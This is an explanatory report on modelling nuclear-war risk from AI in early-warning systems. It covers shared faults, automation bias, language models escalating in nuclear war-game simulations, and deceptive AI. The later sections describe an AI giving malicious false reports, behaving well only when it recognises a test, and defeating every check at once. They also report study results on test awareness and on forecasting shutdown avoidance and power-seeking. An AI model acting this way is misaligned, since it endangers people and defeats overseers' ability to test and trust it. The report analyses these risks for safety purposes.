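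The remedy is to use conditional probabilities. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2024) describes the probability of a scenario as a series of conditional probabilities, which captures the dependence between events. In this example, the second figure should be the chance that operators miss an alert that the redundant systems have already missed, which is about 71% rather than 5%.

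AI makes shared faults likely. If the redundant system runs the same AI model as the main one, the same input will probably produce the same error. Physical parts are less prone to this, since two copies of a radar component rarely wear out at the same moment. Buying the second model from another company helps only partly, because models trained on the same data can learn the same mistakes.

Training data are a particular problem in nuclear warning. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations* (McDonnell, Chesnut and colleagues, 2023), a report by the American research organisation CNA for the State Department, points out that crises and wars are rare, so most of the available data come from peacetime. Every model trained on these data would have the same gap, which would matter most in a crisis.

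Errors can also pass from one program to another. McDonnell and colleagues imagine an AI that tracks an adversary's nuclear forces and gives too much weight to routine movements. Its output feeds a second AI that gives leaders strategic warning. NORAD could base a high-confidence warning on strategic intelligence plus one kind of sensor, but the two would not be independent evidence if the same mistaken program influenced both.

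Shared displays weaken the human check. The operators in Saltini and Pan's tree look at the source data, which requires access to data the AI hasn't processed. An AI-based system would need to keep a direct route to the sensor sites, like the one officers used in 1979, even if it usually seemed redundant.

Two checks can also fail together without sharing a fault if both get worse in the same conditions. Suppose, again for illustration, that one false alert in ten occurs in a crisis, when each check misses 40% of errors instead of 5%. Averaged over all false alerts, the chance that both fail is then 1.8%, about seven times the 0.25% for independent checks that each always miss 5%. Independence is even less plausible for malicious behaviour, since an AI trying to deceive its operators would have a reason to defeat every check at once.

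### AI as a change to the existing inputs

An AI that helped officers assess alarms would affect more than the number of false reports. The table lists inputs to Barrett and colleagues' model and how AI might affect them. Most of these possible effects come from McDonnell and colleagues.

| Input | How AI could raise the risk | How AI could lower it |
|---|---|---|
| Rate of false alarms | It mistakes a lost link to a sensor for an attack | It recognises harmless events more accurately |
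| Time to resolve an alarm | Officers struggle to check an opaque result | It finds contradicting evidence sooner |
| Decision time | Adversaries' AI-enabled forces act faster | It gives earlier warning and speeds up orders |
| Chance that officers promote an alarm | They over-trust the AI or lose the skill to question it | It shows them signs that the alarm is false |
| Chance that a leader launches | The leader misunderstands its answer | Forces more likely to survive an attack make waiting safer |

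The effect of time is the easiest to calculate, using the earlier formula e^(−w/y) for the share of alarms still unresolved after w minutes of decision time. If the average resolution time, y, is 2 minutes, 8% of alarms would remain unresolved after 5 minutes and 2% after 8 minutes. An AI might gain those three minutes by detecting a launch sooner or by speeding up the launch order, which McDonnell and colleagues say takes 5 to 15 minutes to carry out once received. Because only the ratio of w to y matters, an AI could achieve the same reduction within the original 5 minutes by cutting the average resolution time from 2 minutes to 1.25.

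Resolving alarms faster helps less when leaders have almost no time to decide. Barrett and colleagues put the most likely decision time at effectively zero in three of their four cases involving a nearby submarine. With half a minute to decide, halving the average resolution time from 3.5 minutes to 1.75 would lower the share of unresolved alarms only from 87% to 75%. With 3.25 minutes to decide, the same improvement would lower it from 40% to 16%.

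Barrett's team estimated the value of extra decision time, though they did not model AI. They considered cases in which the United States, Russia or both moved their missile submarines so far from the other's coast that the missiles would take as long to arrive as land-based ones, and the other country believed this had been done. The median risk of launch fell from 0.009 a year to 0.005 if one country moved its submarines, and to 0.003 if both did. If leaders would believe a false alarm only in a crisis, the median fell from 0.003 to 0.0003 when both moved. The proportional drop is larger in that case because unresolved display conferences matter only during a crisis.

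The submarine result is an optimistic guide to what AI could do. In a crisis, moving the submarines adds about 16 or 17 minutes to the most likely decision time, and faster software could hardly save that much. But the first few extra minutes help the most, because the share of unresolved alarms falls fastest at the start. Barrett and colleagues also assume that moving submarines changes neither the number of alarms nor the time needed to resolve them. This assumption would not be safe for AI, because the software that saves time would also assess the alarms.

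In the model, officers resolve an alarm by recognising it as false, so a fast answer from an AI doesn't necessarily mean a fast resolution. If the AI quickly but wrongly confirmed the alarm, officers would be more likely to promote it to a missile attack conference. An AI could both shorten the average resolution time and raise the chance of promotion, but the model treats its inputs as uncorrelated unless it makes one conditional on another.

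### What happens if AI reduces the number of alarms?

More accurate software might prevent many alarms. Barrett and colleagues tested lower alarm rates and found that the risk fell less than proportionally, because the chance of promotion rose, as described earlier, and partly offset the drop in alarms.

This finding doesn't apply directly to AI, because the test assumed that alarm rates had been lower ever since 1975. If an AI halved the number of alarms from now on, the record of past alarms and the estimated chance of promotion would not change, so the model's calm-time risk from ordinary alarms would fall by half.

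The real reduction would probably be smaller. An AI would most easily remove the alarms that officers would have dismissed anyway, such as familiar kinds of sensor noise. The remaining alarms would be harder to dismiss, so officers would promote a larger share of them than the historical average. An analyst would need to know which alarms the AI had removed as well as how many.

The old record may also not apply once AI is introduced. The simplified model's 1-in-65 chance of promotion is based on about 63 alarms that officers rejected without modern AI. If an analyst treated none of those cases as relevant, the formula would put the mean chance of promotion at 1/2. With 1.7 serious alarms a year and a 1/3 chance that a leader launches, this gives an illustrative 0.28 launches a year, or one every three or four years.

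That figure is absurd, and it comes from the prior rather than from evidence about AI. But counting all 63 cases would mean assuming that officers will be just as sceptical when an AI advises them. A reasonable analyst would give the old record some weight, but the model has no way to calculate how much.

### Multiplying a base rate by a judged factor

The simplest method leaves the fault tree alone:

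λ_with AI = F × λ_base

A factor F of 1 means that AI has no effect on the risk, 1.2 means that AI raises it by a fifth, and 0.8 means that AI lowers it by a fifth.

In *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) use a formula of this kind to study whether civil wars, proxy wars and other conflicts outside direct great-power war make war between great powers more likely as AI advances. One of their models multiplies the baseline rate of great-power crises by the rate at which crises escalate to war and by an "instability effect", which represents smaller conflicts rather than AI itself. AI is one reason they expect this effect to increase.

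Kempkey and colleagues take the two baseline rates as given and judge only the instability effect. They think it is likely to rise as disinformation and shifting alliances damage relations between great powers, and somewhat likely to rise as smaller wars become testing grounds for AI weapons. These phrases express their confidence that the effect will rise. They warn readers not to treat them as estimates of how much it will rise, so "likely" can't be converted into a factor such as 1.5.

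A multiplier for AI in nuclear warning would have the same weakness. Multiplying Barrett's base-case median of 0.009 a year by an illustrative 1.1 gives 0.0099. The increase of 0.0009 reflects the choice of 1.1 rather than evidence about AI, and it is tiny compared with the uncertainty in the base rate.

The method is still useful for effects that don't belong to any one branch, such as mistrust between governments that suspect each other of automating their forces. An analyst could combine it with a separate branch for AI errors, as long as the factor did not also include those errors and count them twice. Kempkey and colleagues see a similar danger in their own work. The spread of AI capabilities drives several of their pathways, so treating the pathways separately may count it more than once.

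### Would AI lower the risk overall?

*Out of the Loop Again* (2025) summarises the argument that AI can reduce both false alarms and missed attacks by processing a lot of data quickly. Fewer false alarms would directly reduce the risk of inadvertent war, and a surprise first strike would be less likely to succeed if fewer attacks were missed.

Better intelligence before a crisis could also give leaders more time. McDonnell and colleagues note that in 1962 analysts alerted senior officials to Soviet forces in Cuba at least 36 hours after a U-2 flight photographed them. Faster image analysis might have shortened that delay. The researchers also cite Jaganath Sankaran, who proposed in 2019 that an AI could be most useful for arguing against a launch, by pointing out evidence that no attack is under way when everyone in the room is afraid.

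One reply is that governments might use the improvement for something other than safety. Any detector trades off false alarms against missed attacks, so a government with a more accurate system could keep the same number of false alarms and detect fainter signs of an attack. Gains in decision time could also be lost. McDonnell and colleagues warn that if all sides adopt AI to act faster, leaders could have less and less time to decide. In the earlier example, an AI that raised decision time from 5 minutes to 8 would bring no lasting benefit if a rival's faster weapons cut it back to 5.

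AI may also be least reliable in the situations that matter most, because there is still little data from real nuclear crises. McDonnell and colleagues also describe current systems as narrow and brittle, but that description is out of date. They did their research mainly in 2021 and early 2022, and AI has become far more general since then.

The report by McDonnell and colleagues doesn't conclude whether AI would raise or lower nuclear risk, because the effect depends on which systems each country builds and how it uses them. Suppose, for illustration, that AI reduces the existing risk by 10%. With a base rate of 0.009 a year, that is a reduction of 0.0009. AI lowers the net risk if its own false alerts add only 0.000025, as in the example with independent checks, but raises it slightly if they add 0.001, as in the example with shared faults. The two effects cancel out when a single fault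 defeats both checks in about 9% of false alerts.

Whether adding AI does more good than harm depends just as much on how dangerous the present system is. If the existing risk is 0.0002 a year, the bottom of Barrett's interval, a 10% reduction lowers it by only 0.00002, and even the AI with independent checks does slightly more harm than good. If the existing risk is 0.07 a year, the same percentage reduction lowers it by 0.007, which easily outweighs the harm from shared faults. People may therefore disagree about AI in early warning because they disagree about how safe the current system is.

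### Would leaders ever defer to an AI?

Some of these calculations would not matter if no leader would launch nuclear weapons because of an AI's report. There is some evidence that none would. In 2016 General Robin Rand, who commanded the US Air Force's nuclear bombers and missiles, said that he wanted a human in the loop on nuclear missions. Shanahan, then head of the Pentagon's AI centre, said in 2019 that nuclear command and control was the one area where he hesitated to use AI. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, note that Petrov didn't believe the Soviet system in 1983 even though it reported an attack with the "highest" confidence. If this view is right, the last probability in the event tree should be close to zero.

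But leaders could act on an AI's error without knowingly deferring to one. They would normally hear an assessment from officers, who might have relied on the AI without saying so. This is why Saltini and Pan think a promise to keep humans in the loop does little by itself to reduce the risk. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) points out that human operators were also in the loop in 2003, when American Patriot missile batteries shot down several friendly aircraft.

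A leader who consulted an AI directly could also misunderstand it. McDonnell and colleagues give the example of a leader who asks whether a nuclear attack is likely. The AI takes "likely" to mean a probability above 50% and answers yes, but the leader takes the answer to mean something closer to certainty. The AI could then push the leader towards a launch even though it was working as designed.

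Reluctance to rely on AI may also fade. Officers who have watched a program give correct answers for years may stop questioning it, and they may get worse at assessing the raw data from lack of practice. Estimates of how often people accept a machine's wrong answers should come from experiments, since public statements by generals are poor evidence.

Refusing to trust AI would also remove most of its benefits. A program that correctly identifies an alarm as false shortens the conference only if officers believe it. An analyst who assumes that officers will trust the AI only when it is right leaves out the risk that they will believe its errors. In the simplest case, where officers trust all of its reports equally, more trust increases the benefits and harms in the same proportion.

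People may not trust an AI's warnings and reassurances equally. In a crisis, leaders who already expect an attack may believe an AI that confirms it and dismiss one that contradicts it. Sankaran's proposal for an AI that argues against launching would face this difficulty. A model could use separate probabilities for people accepting a warning and accepting a reassurance.

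## How often would AI errors occur and be believed?

A false report from an AI adds to the risk of war only if people act on it. The branch for AI errors therefore needs estimates of how many false reports the AI makes in a year and how likely staff and leaders are to accept one. No public operating records exist for either, so analysts have to rely on arithmetic, laboratory experiments and accidents involving other weapons.

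### Most alarms would be false

Suppose, for illustration, that sensors send an AI 10,000 harmless events a year, such as sunlit clouds, fires and rocket tests. The AI has a false-positive rate of 1 in 10,000, meaning that it mistakes one in every 10,000 harmless events for an attack. It would then raise one false alarm a year. Suppose also that a real attack has a yearly probability of 0.001 and that the AI would certainly detect it. The share of alarms that are real is

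0.001 / (0.001 + 1) ≈ 0.001

Only about 1 alarm in 1,000 would be real, even though the AI classifies 99.99% of harmless events correctly. An officer who took "99.99% accurate" to mean that an alarm was 99.99% likely to be real would greatly overestimate the chance of a real attack. The false-positive rate would have to fall to 1 in 10 million for an alarm to be as likely real as false.

Confirmation from a separate sensor makes an alarm much more likely to be real. If a radar wrongly confirmed one false alarm in 1,000, and its errors were independent of the AI's, a confirmed alarm would have about an even chance of being real.

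An alarm is also more likely to be real during a crisis. Suppose the chance of an attack during a three-week crisis is 1%, and harmless events occur at the usual rate. The AI would process about 575 of them and raise 0.058 false alarms on average, so an alarm would have about a 15% chance of being real. Officers would be right to take it more seriously than the same alarm in a quiet year, although it would still probably be false. A model that uses one acceptance probability for the whole year doesn't account for this difference.

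### The detection threshold

A classifier typically gives each event a score and reports an attack when the score passes a threshold that its operators choose. A lower threshold catches more attacks but causes more false alarms. In the illustrative table below, scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 for harmless events and mean 5 for real attacks, both with a standard deviation of 1.

| Threshold | False alarms per year | Share of attacks missed |
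|---|---|---|
| 3.09 | 10 | 3% |
| 3.72 | 1 | 10% |
| 4.26 | 0.1 | 23% |

The software is the same in every row. Lowering the threshold from 4.26 to 3.72 detects another 13% of attacks, but if an attack is expected once in 1,000 years, it also produces nearly 7,000 extra false alarms for each extra attack detected. A government that relies on submarines might find that unacceptable, while one that expects to lose its silos in a surprise attack might accept it, especially if it trusts its officers to screen out the false alarms.

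Better software can improve both columns by moving the two groups of scores further apart. If attacks had a mean score of 6, the middle threshold would miss only 1% of them. But analysts can't predict the number of false alarms from an accuracy figure alone, because operators can move the threshold after the tests. They might well lower it in a crisis, when leaders are most afraid of missing an attack.

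### Why test accuracy is a weak guide

Engineers could estimate the false-positive rate by running the AI alongside the existing warning system without letting anyone act on its reports. If the AI raised no false alarms in three years and 30,000 harmless events, the zero-failure bound on the rate would be 1 in 10,000 at 95% confidence. At 10,000 events a year, that still allows one false alarm a year, and the bound holds only if later events resemble the ones in the trial.

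Tests may underestimate the rate of false alarms if they contain only familiar kinds of events. Suppose, for illustration, that an AI assesses 10,000 events a year, that 1% are of an unfamiliar kind, and that it mistakes one in 100 of these for an attack. If the 9,900 familiar events caused about one false alarm a year, the 100 unfamiliar ones would cause another, and a test that contained only familiar events would miss half of the total. If a crisis brought new exercises, jamming and troop movements, and the unfamiliar share rose to 10%, there would be about 11 false alarms a year.

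The share of attacks that an AI would miss is even harder to measure. Rautenbach (2022), in *On Integrating Artificial Intelligence With Nuclear Control*, points out that launch records are extensive for older ballistic missiles but that newer ones may require simulated data, and that nobody has data from a real nuclear attack of the kind these systems must detect. An AI could learn to recognise the simulation and then fail on real data. Rautenbach also gives examples of brittleness, in which a capable program fails after a small change in its input. One or two random pixels on the screen ruined the play of an AI that had consistently won Atari games, and rotating the objects in a picture confused some of the best image classifiers. These examples date from 2019 or earlier, and newer systems may cope with those particular changes, but testers still can't include conditions nobody has thought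 of.

Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026) conclude in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* that staff would have to check every AI report of incoming missiles. High accuracy in tests describes the AI's average performance and can't rule out a rare false detection, and a single one could lead to an unjustified launch. But checking every report could use up the minutes the AI had saved, and the alternative is to trust the AI without checking.

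### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is undue trust in a machine's output. The opposite error, algorithm aversion, is rejecting a machine's advice when it deserves trust. In a warning centre, automation bias could lead officers to accept a false alarm, and algorithm aversion could lead them to ignore an AI's correct assessment that no attack was under way.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment in a military setting. About 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China, had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy's. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether they described the adviser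 as extensively tested or still in testing.

Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from an AI, the chance of switching was 19% for the people least familiar with AI, 29% for those with middling familiarity, and 22% for the most familiar. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the peak to overconfidence among people who know a little about AI but don't yet know its limits. If that applies to officers, a short introductory course might make them defer to AI more than no course would.

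However, none of these percentages measures the rate of automation bias, because switching was often correct. They count people who misidentified the aircraft and then followed correct advice together with those who gave up a correct answer, and only the second group is relevant to a warning model.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, come closer to that figure. In May 2025 they gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were also 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where a careful participant could see the right answer, they estimated that cadets followed wrong AI advice 8.3% of the time (95% confidence interval 4.4% to 12.1%) and the comparison group 18.2% of the time (15.0% to 21.3%). These estimates adjust for differences such as age, sex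 and practice scores. The paper's raw figures are lower, at 3.9% and 9.0%, but they appear to be shares of all rounds with AI advice, whether the advice was right or wrong.

The illustrative event tree in the previous section assumed that operators would miss 5% of the false alerts that reached them. Using the cadets' rate of 8.3% instead would raise the tree's result by about two-thirds, and using the public's rate of 18.2% would multiply it by 3.6.

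Even the adjusted rates probably understate how often people abandon a correct judgment, because they seem to include rounds in which a participant had already made the same mistake as the AI and so had no correct answer to abandon. The estimate is also imprecise, because there were only 20 cases of cadets following wrong advice.

Training may not explain the encouraging gap between cadets and the public. Cadets were already much better at the task, correctly identifying 77% of aircraft in practice, compared with 52% for the public. With only two possible answers, 52% is close to guessing, and people who are guessing have good reason to listen to advice. Adjusting for practice scores only partly addresses this. The public also took the survey in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, while the cadets took it three years later. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they can't prove West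 Point's training made the difference.

Cadets also switched more often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested (8.5% of rounds, counting human and AI advisers together) than when they described it as still in testing (4.6%). This is sensible if the description is accurate. But any AI in a nuclear warning centre would have a record of extensive testing, and officers would probably trust it more because of that record, even when it was wrong.

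The experiment provides less evidence about algorithm aversion. Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds, but this count appears to include people who were right from the start and kept their answer, so it can't be used as the probability that officers would dismiss an AI's reassurance.

### Fewer errors may make each error more convincing

A 2016 research review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, suggests that the rate of false reports and the chance that people accept them are linked. Estimating the two separately could therefore be a mistake. People made significantly more automation-bias errors with a machine that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied, because users stay more alert when a machine is unreliable.

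For example, if an AI made one false report a year and staff believed 5% of its false reports, they would accept 0.05 false reports a year. An improved AI that made one false report every five years would produce the same number if staff believed 25% of them. Whether trust would rise that much in a warning centre is unknown, but an analyst who lowers the error rate without changing the acceptance rate is assuming that officers won't trust the AI more as it improves.

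### Patriot, Vincennes and Gaza

Real operations provide evidence that a survey can't, because trained crews are making decisions on which lives depend. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 in separate incidents, killing three aircrew. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the accidents partly to failures in the system's automated tracking and its ability to tell friendly aircraft from enemy missiles. The system made the first error, but people made it worse by following the established practice of leaving the system on its automated settings.

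The Patriot cases show that trained crews can act on a false identification when they have very little time, but not how often they do so. To calculate that rate, an analyst would need to know how many false identifications Patriot crews saw in 2003 and how many they rejected, but the published accounts concentrate on the fatal ones. The cases also suggest that individual psychology is only part of the explanation, since a sceptical officer may make little difference if procedure requires staff to follow the machine.

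Accidents can also happen when people trust a machine too little. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification and relied on their own mistaken judgment. Analysts therefore shouldn't assume that people who distrust machines are safer.

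More recent evidence comes from Gaza, where the Israeli military has used an AI system called Lavender to identify suspected militants. Amoroso and colleagues cite press reports, based on anonymous sources, that Lavender was wrong in about 10% of cases and that staff sometimes spent only 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike. Kahn and colleagues think the early claim about reviews lasting seconds was probably incorrect, and that the military's own rules on what level of confidence was acceptable explain how it used the system. Either way, commanders strongly influenced how much checking took place. Nuclear warning staff would not be under pressure to approve a daily quota of targets, but they would have only minutes to decide.

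### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Researchers have also asked how AI would behave if it gave strategic advice or made the decisions itself. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three language models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, both sides simultaneously chose from 30 actions ranging from surrender to full-scale nuclear war. They could also announce one action and take another. The percentages below are out of the 14 times each model played a side, counting both sides of a game against itself.

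| Model | Reached tactical nuclear use | Reached threats of a strategic strike | Reached strategic nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The last column is based on only three events. Gemini deliberately chose strategic war once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because of a rule that simulated accidents by occasionally replacing a player's choice with a more aggressive one. The model had chosen a final nuclear warning in one game and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other.

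GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games and in all of its games with a deadline, where it often faced defeat if it waited. Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so other differences between the scenarios may explain some of the increase. No model in any game chose even a minimal concession, and the most conciliatory action any of them took was to return to the starting position.

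In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) used single questions instead of long games. They tested eight American and Chinese models on 151 scenarios written by specialists, 76 of them about escalation in a crisis. They produced 9,514 prompts by changing the country the model advised and adding sentences to the scenario. Each model answered every prompt five times, which gave about 380,000 responses.

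In the escalation scenarios, the share of answers that recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons ranged from 8% for ERNIE (from the Chinese company Baidu) to 23% for GLM (from Zhipu AI). Nearly all of these answers recommended threats. No model recommended using nuclear weapons in more than 2% of answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did.

The wording of the prompt affected some models more than others. In one version, Jensen and colleagues added sentences saying that the country's survival was at stake and raising a strategic nuclear strike as a possible response. This increased the share of nuclear answers by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek, 4.2 for GPT-5.2 and 4.1 for GLM, but did not change it significantly for the other five models. The country being advised mattered more than the wording. Averaged over all the models, the share was 31% when they advised North Korea and about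 10% when they advised the United States. Some of that difference may reflect real doctrine, since some states threaten to use nuclear weapons early.

The models often answered the same prompt differently. All five answers matched for only 43% of the escalation prompts, and for 24% a model gave both nuclear and non-nuclear answers. An officer who asked only once could get a nuclear threat without learning that asking again would have produced a milder answer.

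### Why these rates aren't launch probabilities

The two studies give very different rates of nuclear use, partly because they counted different things. Payne found it in at least 64% of whole games, which averaged about 16 turns, while Jensen's team found it in under 2% of single answers. If a model had an independent 2% chance of choosing nuclear use on each turn, it would choose it at least once in about 28% of 16-turn games. The remaining gap must come from other differences, such as the models, the scenarios, the available actions and whether an opponent hits back.

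Multiplying such figures by the probability of a crisis does not give a meaningful estimate. For example, multiplying an illustrative crisis probability of 0.02 a year by the 86% from Payne's games gives 1.7% a year, but its closeness to the mean launch probability in Barrett and colleagues' model is a coincidence. Payne's scenarios put the players in a severe confrontation and gave them command of nuclear forces, and no government has said that it will give an AI such authority. The models were also not subject to the hesitation, legal advice and fear of death that affect real leaders. Jensen and colleagues collected no human answers for comparison, so their rates don't show whether the models are more aggressive than people.

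An AI in a warning centre would also have a different task from the models in the strategy-game simulations, because it would report whether missiles were in flight. A model's tendency to make nuclear threats in a game is weak evidence of how often it would mistake a cloud for a missile. The simulations are more relevant to a language model that summarises the situation or drafts options for a leader. *Devil on the Shoulder* (2026), a conference paper, argues that such advice from AI may bias decision-makers towards aggression. Estimating that effect would require experiments in which people made decisions after receiving the advice.

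The simulations can still help analysts decide what to vary in a model and what to test before deployment. Payne's results suggest testing a system both with and without a deadline, because GPT-5.2 would have looked cautious in the open-ended games alone. The results from Jensen's team suggest asking every question several times and varying the country and the wording. DeepSeek and GLM come from different companies, but their answers on escalation were more alike than those of any other pair, which supports the earlier point about buying a second model from another supplier.

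### The evidence for each input

The only measured rates that fit a step in the event tree come from the experiments with people, and the task in those experiments was very different from nuclear warning.

| Input | Best evidence | Distance from a real warning centre |
|---|---|---|
| False reports by the AI per year | No public service record; the rates above are illustrative | Very large: results would depend on the system, its threshold and unfamiliar events |
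| Share of real attacks missed | Missile-test records and simulations, as Rautenbach describes | Very large: no data from a real nuclear attack |
| Chance that staff accept a false report | 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public, from Kahn and colleagues | Large: future officers, but identifying aircraft in a survey, alone and with nothing at stake |
| Effect of familiarity with AI on acceptance | Switching rates of 19%, 29% and 22%, from Horowitz and Kahn | Large: members of the public, with right and wrong advice mixed together |
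| Acceptance under combat pressure | Two Patriot accidents in 2003 | Moderate: trained crews with little time, but no rate and no chain of conferences |
| Chance that an AI adviser recommends nuclear use | Under 2% of answers in the benchmark by Jensen and colleagues; 64% to 86% of games for Payne, where models acted as leaders | Very large: invented crises, and no human decision-maker |

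## How is the frequency of malicious AI behaviour chosen?

An AI that deliberately reported missiles it knew were not there would add a branch to the fault tree much like the one for mistakes, but the frequency of this behaviour is harder to estimate. Engineers can measure how often a classifier confuses cloud with a missile plume by testing it on many examples of cloud, but an AI with a harmful aim might behave perfectly in every test and every year without a crisis. No government or company has publicly reported malicious behaviour by an AI in a nuclear warning system, so analysts must choose a frequency from indirect evidence, and different kinds of evidence lead to very different numbers.

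### What the frequency counts

Analysts can count malicious behaviour per output, per opportunity, per deployed model or per year. The fault tree uses an annual rate, so they have to convert the other measures to that. The figures in this table are illustrative except for the crisis rate, which is the mean from Barrett and colleagues' model.

| Unit | Illustrative frequency | What the conversion needs | Malicious reports per year |
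|---|---|---|---|
| Per output | 1 in a million reports | 100,000 reports a year | 0.1 |
| Per opportunity | 1 in 100 crises | 0.027 crises a year | 0.00027 |
| Per deployed model | 1 in 1,000 models has a harmful aim | 50% yearly chance that such a model acts | 0.0005 |

One in a million sounds like the safest of these frequencies, but it produces by far the highest annual rate.

The frequency should exclude honest mistakes, because another branch of the model already covers them. In a report on how people might lose control of AI systems, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) note that such "pure malfunctions" might still occur even if researchers solved misalignment. Lies and errors are harder to separate in test results, because a false statement could be either.

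### A million clean tests

Suppose an AI assesses a million test events and never gives a malicious report. The zero-failure bound, 3/n at 95% confidence, is then 3 in a million per event. If the AI assesses 100,000 events a year in service, a rate that high would produce 0.3 malicious reports a year, and the chance of at least one would be

1 − e^(−0.3) ≈ 26%

Even a million clean tests can't rule out a one-in-four chance of a malicious report each year.

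The 26% is an upper bound, and the true rate may be zero. For a single best estimate, an analyst could use the uniform prior that Barrett and colleagues applied to leaders' decisions, which gives a mean of about 1 in a million per event, or a yearly chance of about 10%. Ten million clean tests would lower the yearly chance to 1%. These figures reflect the amount of testing more than the AI's behaviour, because they depend only on the number of tests.

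The bound also assumes that testers recognise every malicious report. If they recognise only half, the bound doubles. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) allowed for missed cases in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a study at the AI company OpenAI. They searched about 700,000 real ChatGPT conversations for unknown kinds of misbehaviour, and assumed that they would notice a new kind only if it appeared at least ten times. Also allowing for up to ten new kinds, they calculated a detection limit of about 2.9 per 100,000 conversations, nearly seven times the 3/n bound for the same sample.

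*Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, from the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, also points out that an AI typically spends more time in service than in training. A constant chance of malicious behaviour per event could therefore be low enough to escape notice at first but high enough to make such behaviour likely eventually. For example, an AI that gave a malicious report once in 2 million events on average would have a 61% chance of passing a million tests. Over 20 years at 100,000 events a year, it would have a 63% chance of giving at least one malicious report.

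### When a model can tell that it is being tested

These calculations are valid only if the AI behaves the same way in tests as in service. An AI that can recognise a test could behave well during it and maliciously in service.

Current language models recognise most conventional tests. Williams and colleagues gave transcripts to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. In every group of conventional tests, it labelled 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts as tests, but it did so for only 5.38% of real conversations. It seemed to recognise most of the tests from obvious cues, such as exam-style questions.

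Recognising a test when asked is different from thinking about it unprompted. In 1.2% to 26.8% of samples from tests designed to reveal misalignment, GPT-5.2 mentioned in its written reasoning that it was being tested. It did so in 0.018% of real conversations. Williams and colleagues got much closer to real conditions by taking real conversations up to a user's latest message and having the model write the next reply. All three of their measures of test awareness were then within a factor of 2.6 of the rates in real use.

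Newer models don't seem to be less aware of being tested. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's report on its tests of that model, describes a similar exercise with coding tasks from its own staff. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 0.76% in the original work. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, found much higher rates in its own scenarios, where Astra expressed awareness in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. Apollo had only three days for its tests, and concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way.

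A model that recognises it is being tested isn't necessarily hiding anything. When OpenAI left out every task in which either model mentioned a test, Astra still received about 57% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol. Test awareness therefore doesn't seem to explain Astra's better result in that comparison, although a model may recognise a test without mentioning it in its reasoning.

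Suppose, for illustration, that an AI would give a malicious report only when it believed an event was real, and that it recognised 99% of tests. Of a million clean tests, only 10,000 would be evidence about its behaviour in service. The upper bound on the frequency of malicious reports would rise from 3 in a million events to 3 in 10,000. At 100,000 events a year, that allows up to 30 malicious reports a year instead of 0.3. If the AI recognised every test, the clean results would provide no bound at all.

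A trial alongside the existing warning system would give the AI real sensor data instead of artificial tests. But testers can't arrange a real nuclear crisis, and an AI with access to news or intelligence reports might easily recognise a simulated one. The Alignment Research Center describes the general problem that a deceptive system could wait for a particular input that it expects to receive one day but that testers can't produce.

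### Extrapolating from rare bad outputs

Testers usually record only one or a few answers to each prompt. A prompt that would produce a harmful answer once in 1,000 attempts nearly always passes such a test, and *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) warns that this may create a false sense of security. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, instead measure each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that it produces the unwanted behaviour. They then use the highest probabilities in a small set of prompts to predict the highest probability in a much larger set.

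Their formula for the worst of n prompts, with elicitation probability Q(n), is

−log Q(n) = c × n^(−k)

The formula's constants, c and k, are estimated from the ten highest probabilities in the test. Suppose, for illustration, that the worst of 100 prompts has a 1 in 10⁶ chance of producing a harmful answer, and the worst of 1,000 has a 1 in 10⁴ chance. The exponent has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4. Under the formula, it falls by another third each time the number of prompts grows tenfold, giving about 1 in 460 for the worst of 10,000 prompts and 1 in 60 for the worst of 100,000. A test could therefore reveal a growing danger before any harmful answer appears.

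Jones and colleagues' forecasts were fairly good. When they used 900 prompts to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about requests for dangerous chemical and biological information were within a factor of ten of the actual value. They also wrote multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and similar behaviour, and gave an Anthropic model 100,000 different sets of background instructions. They forecast how often the instructions would lead the model to prefer the misaligned answer, using samples in which it never did. The average error was a factor of about 11, compared with more than 12,000 for a simpler statistical method.

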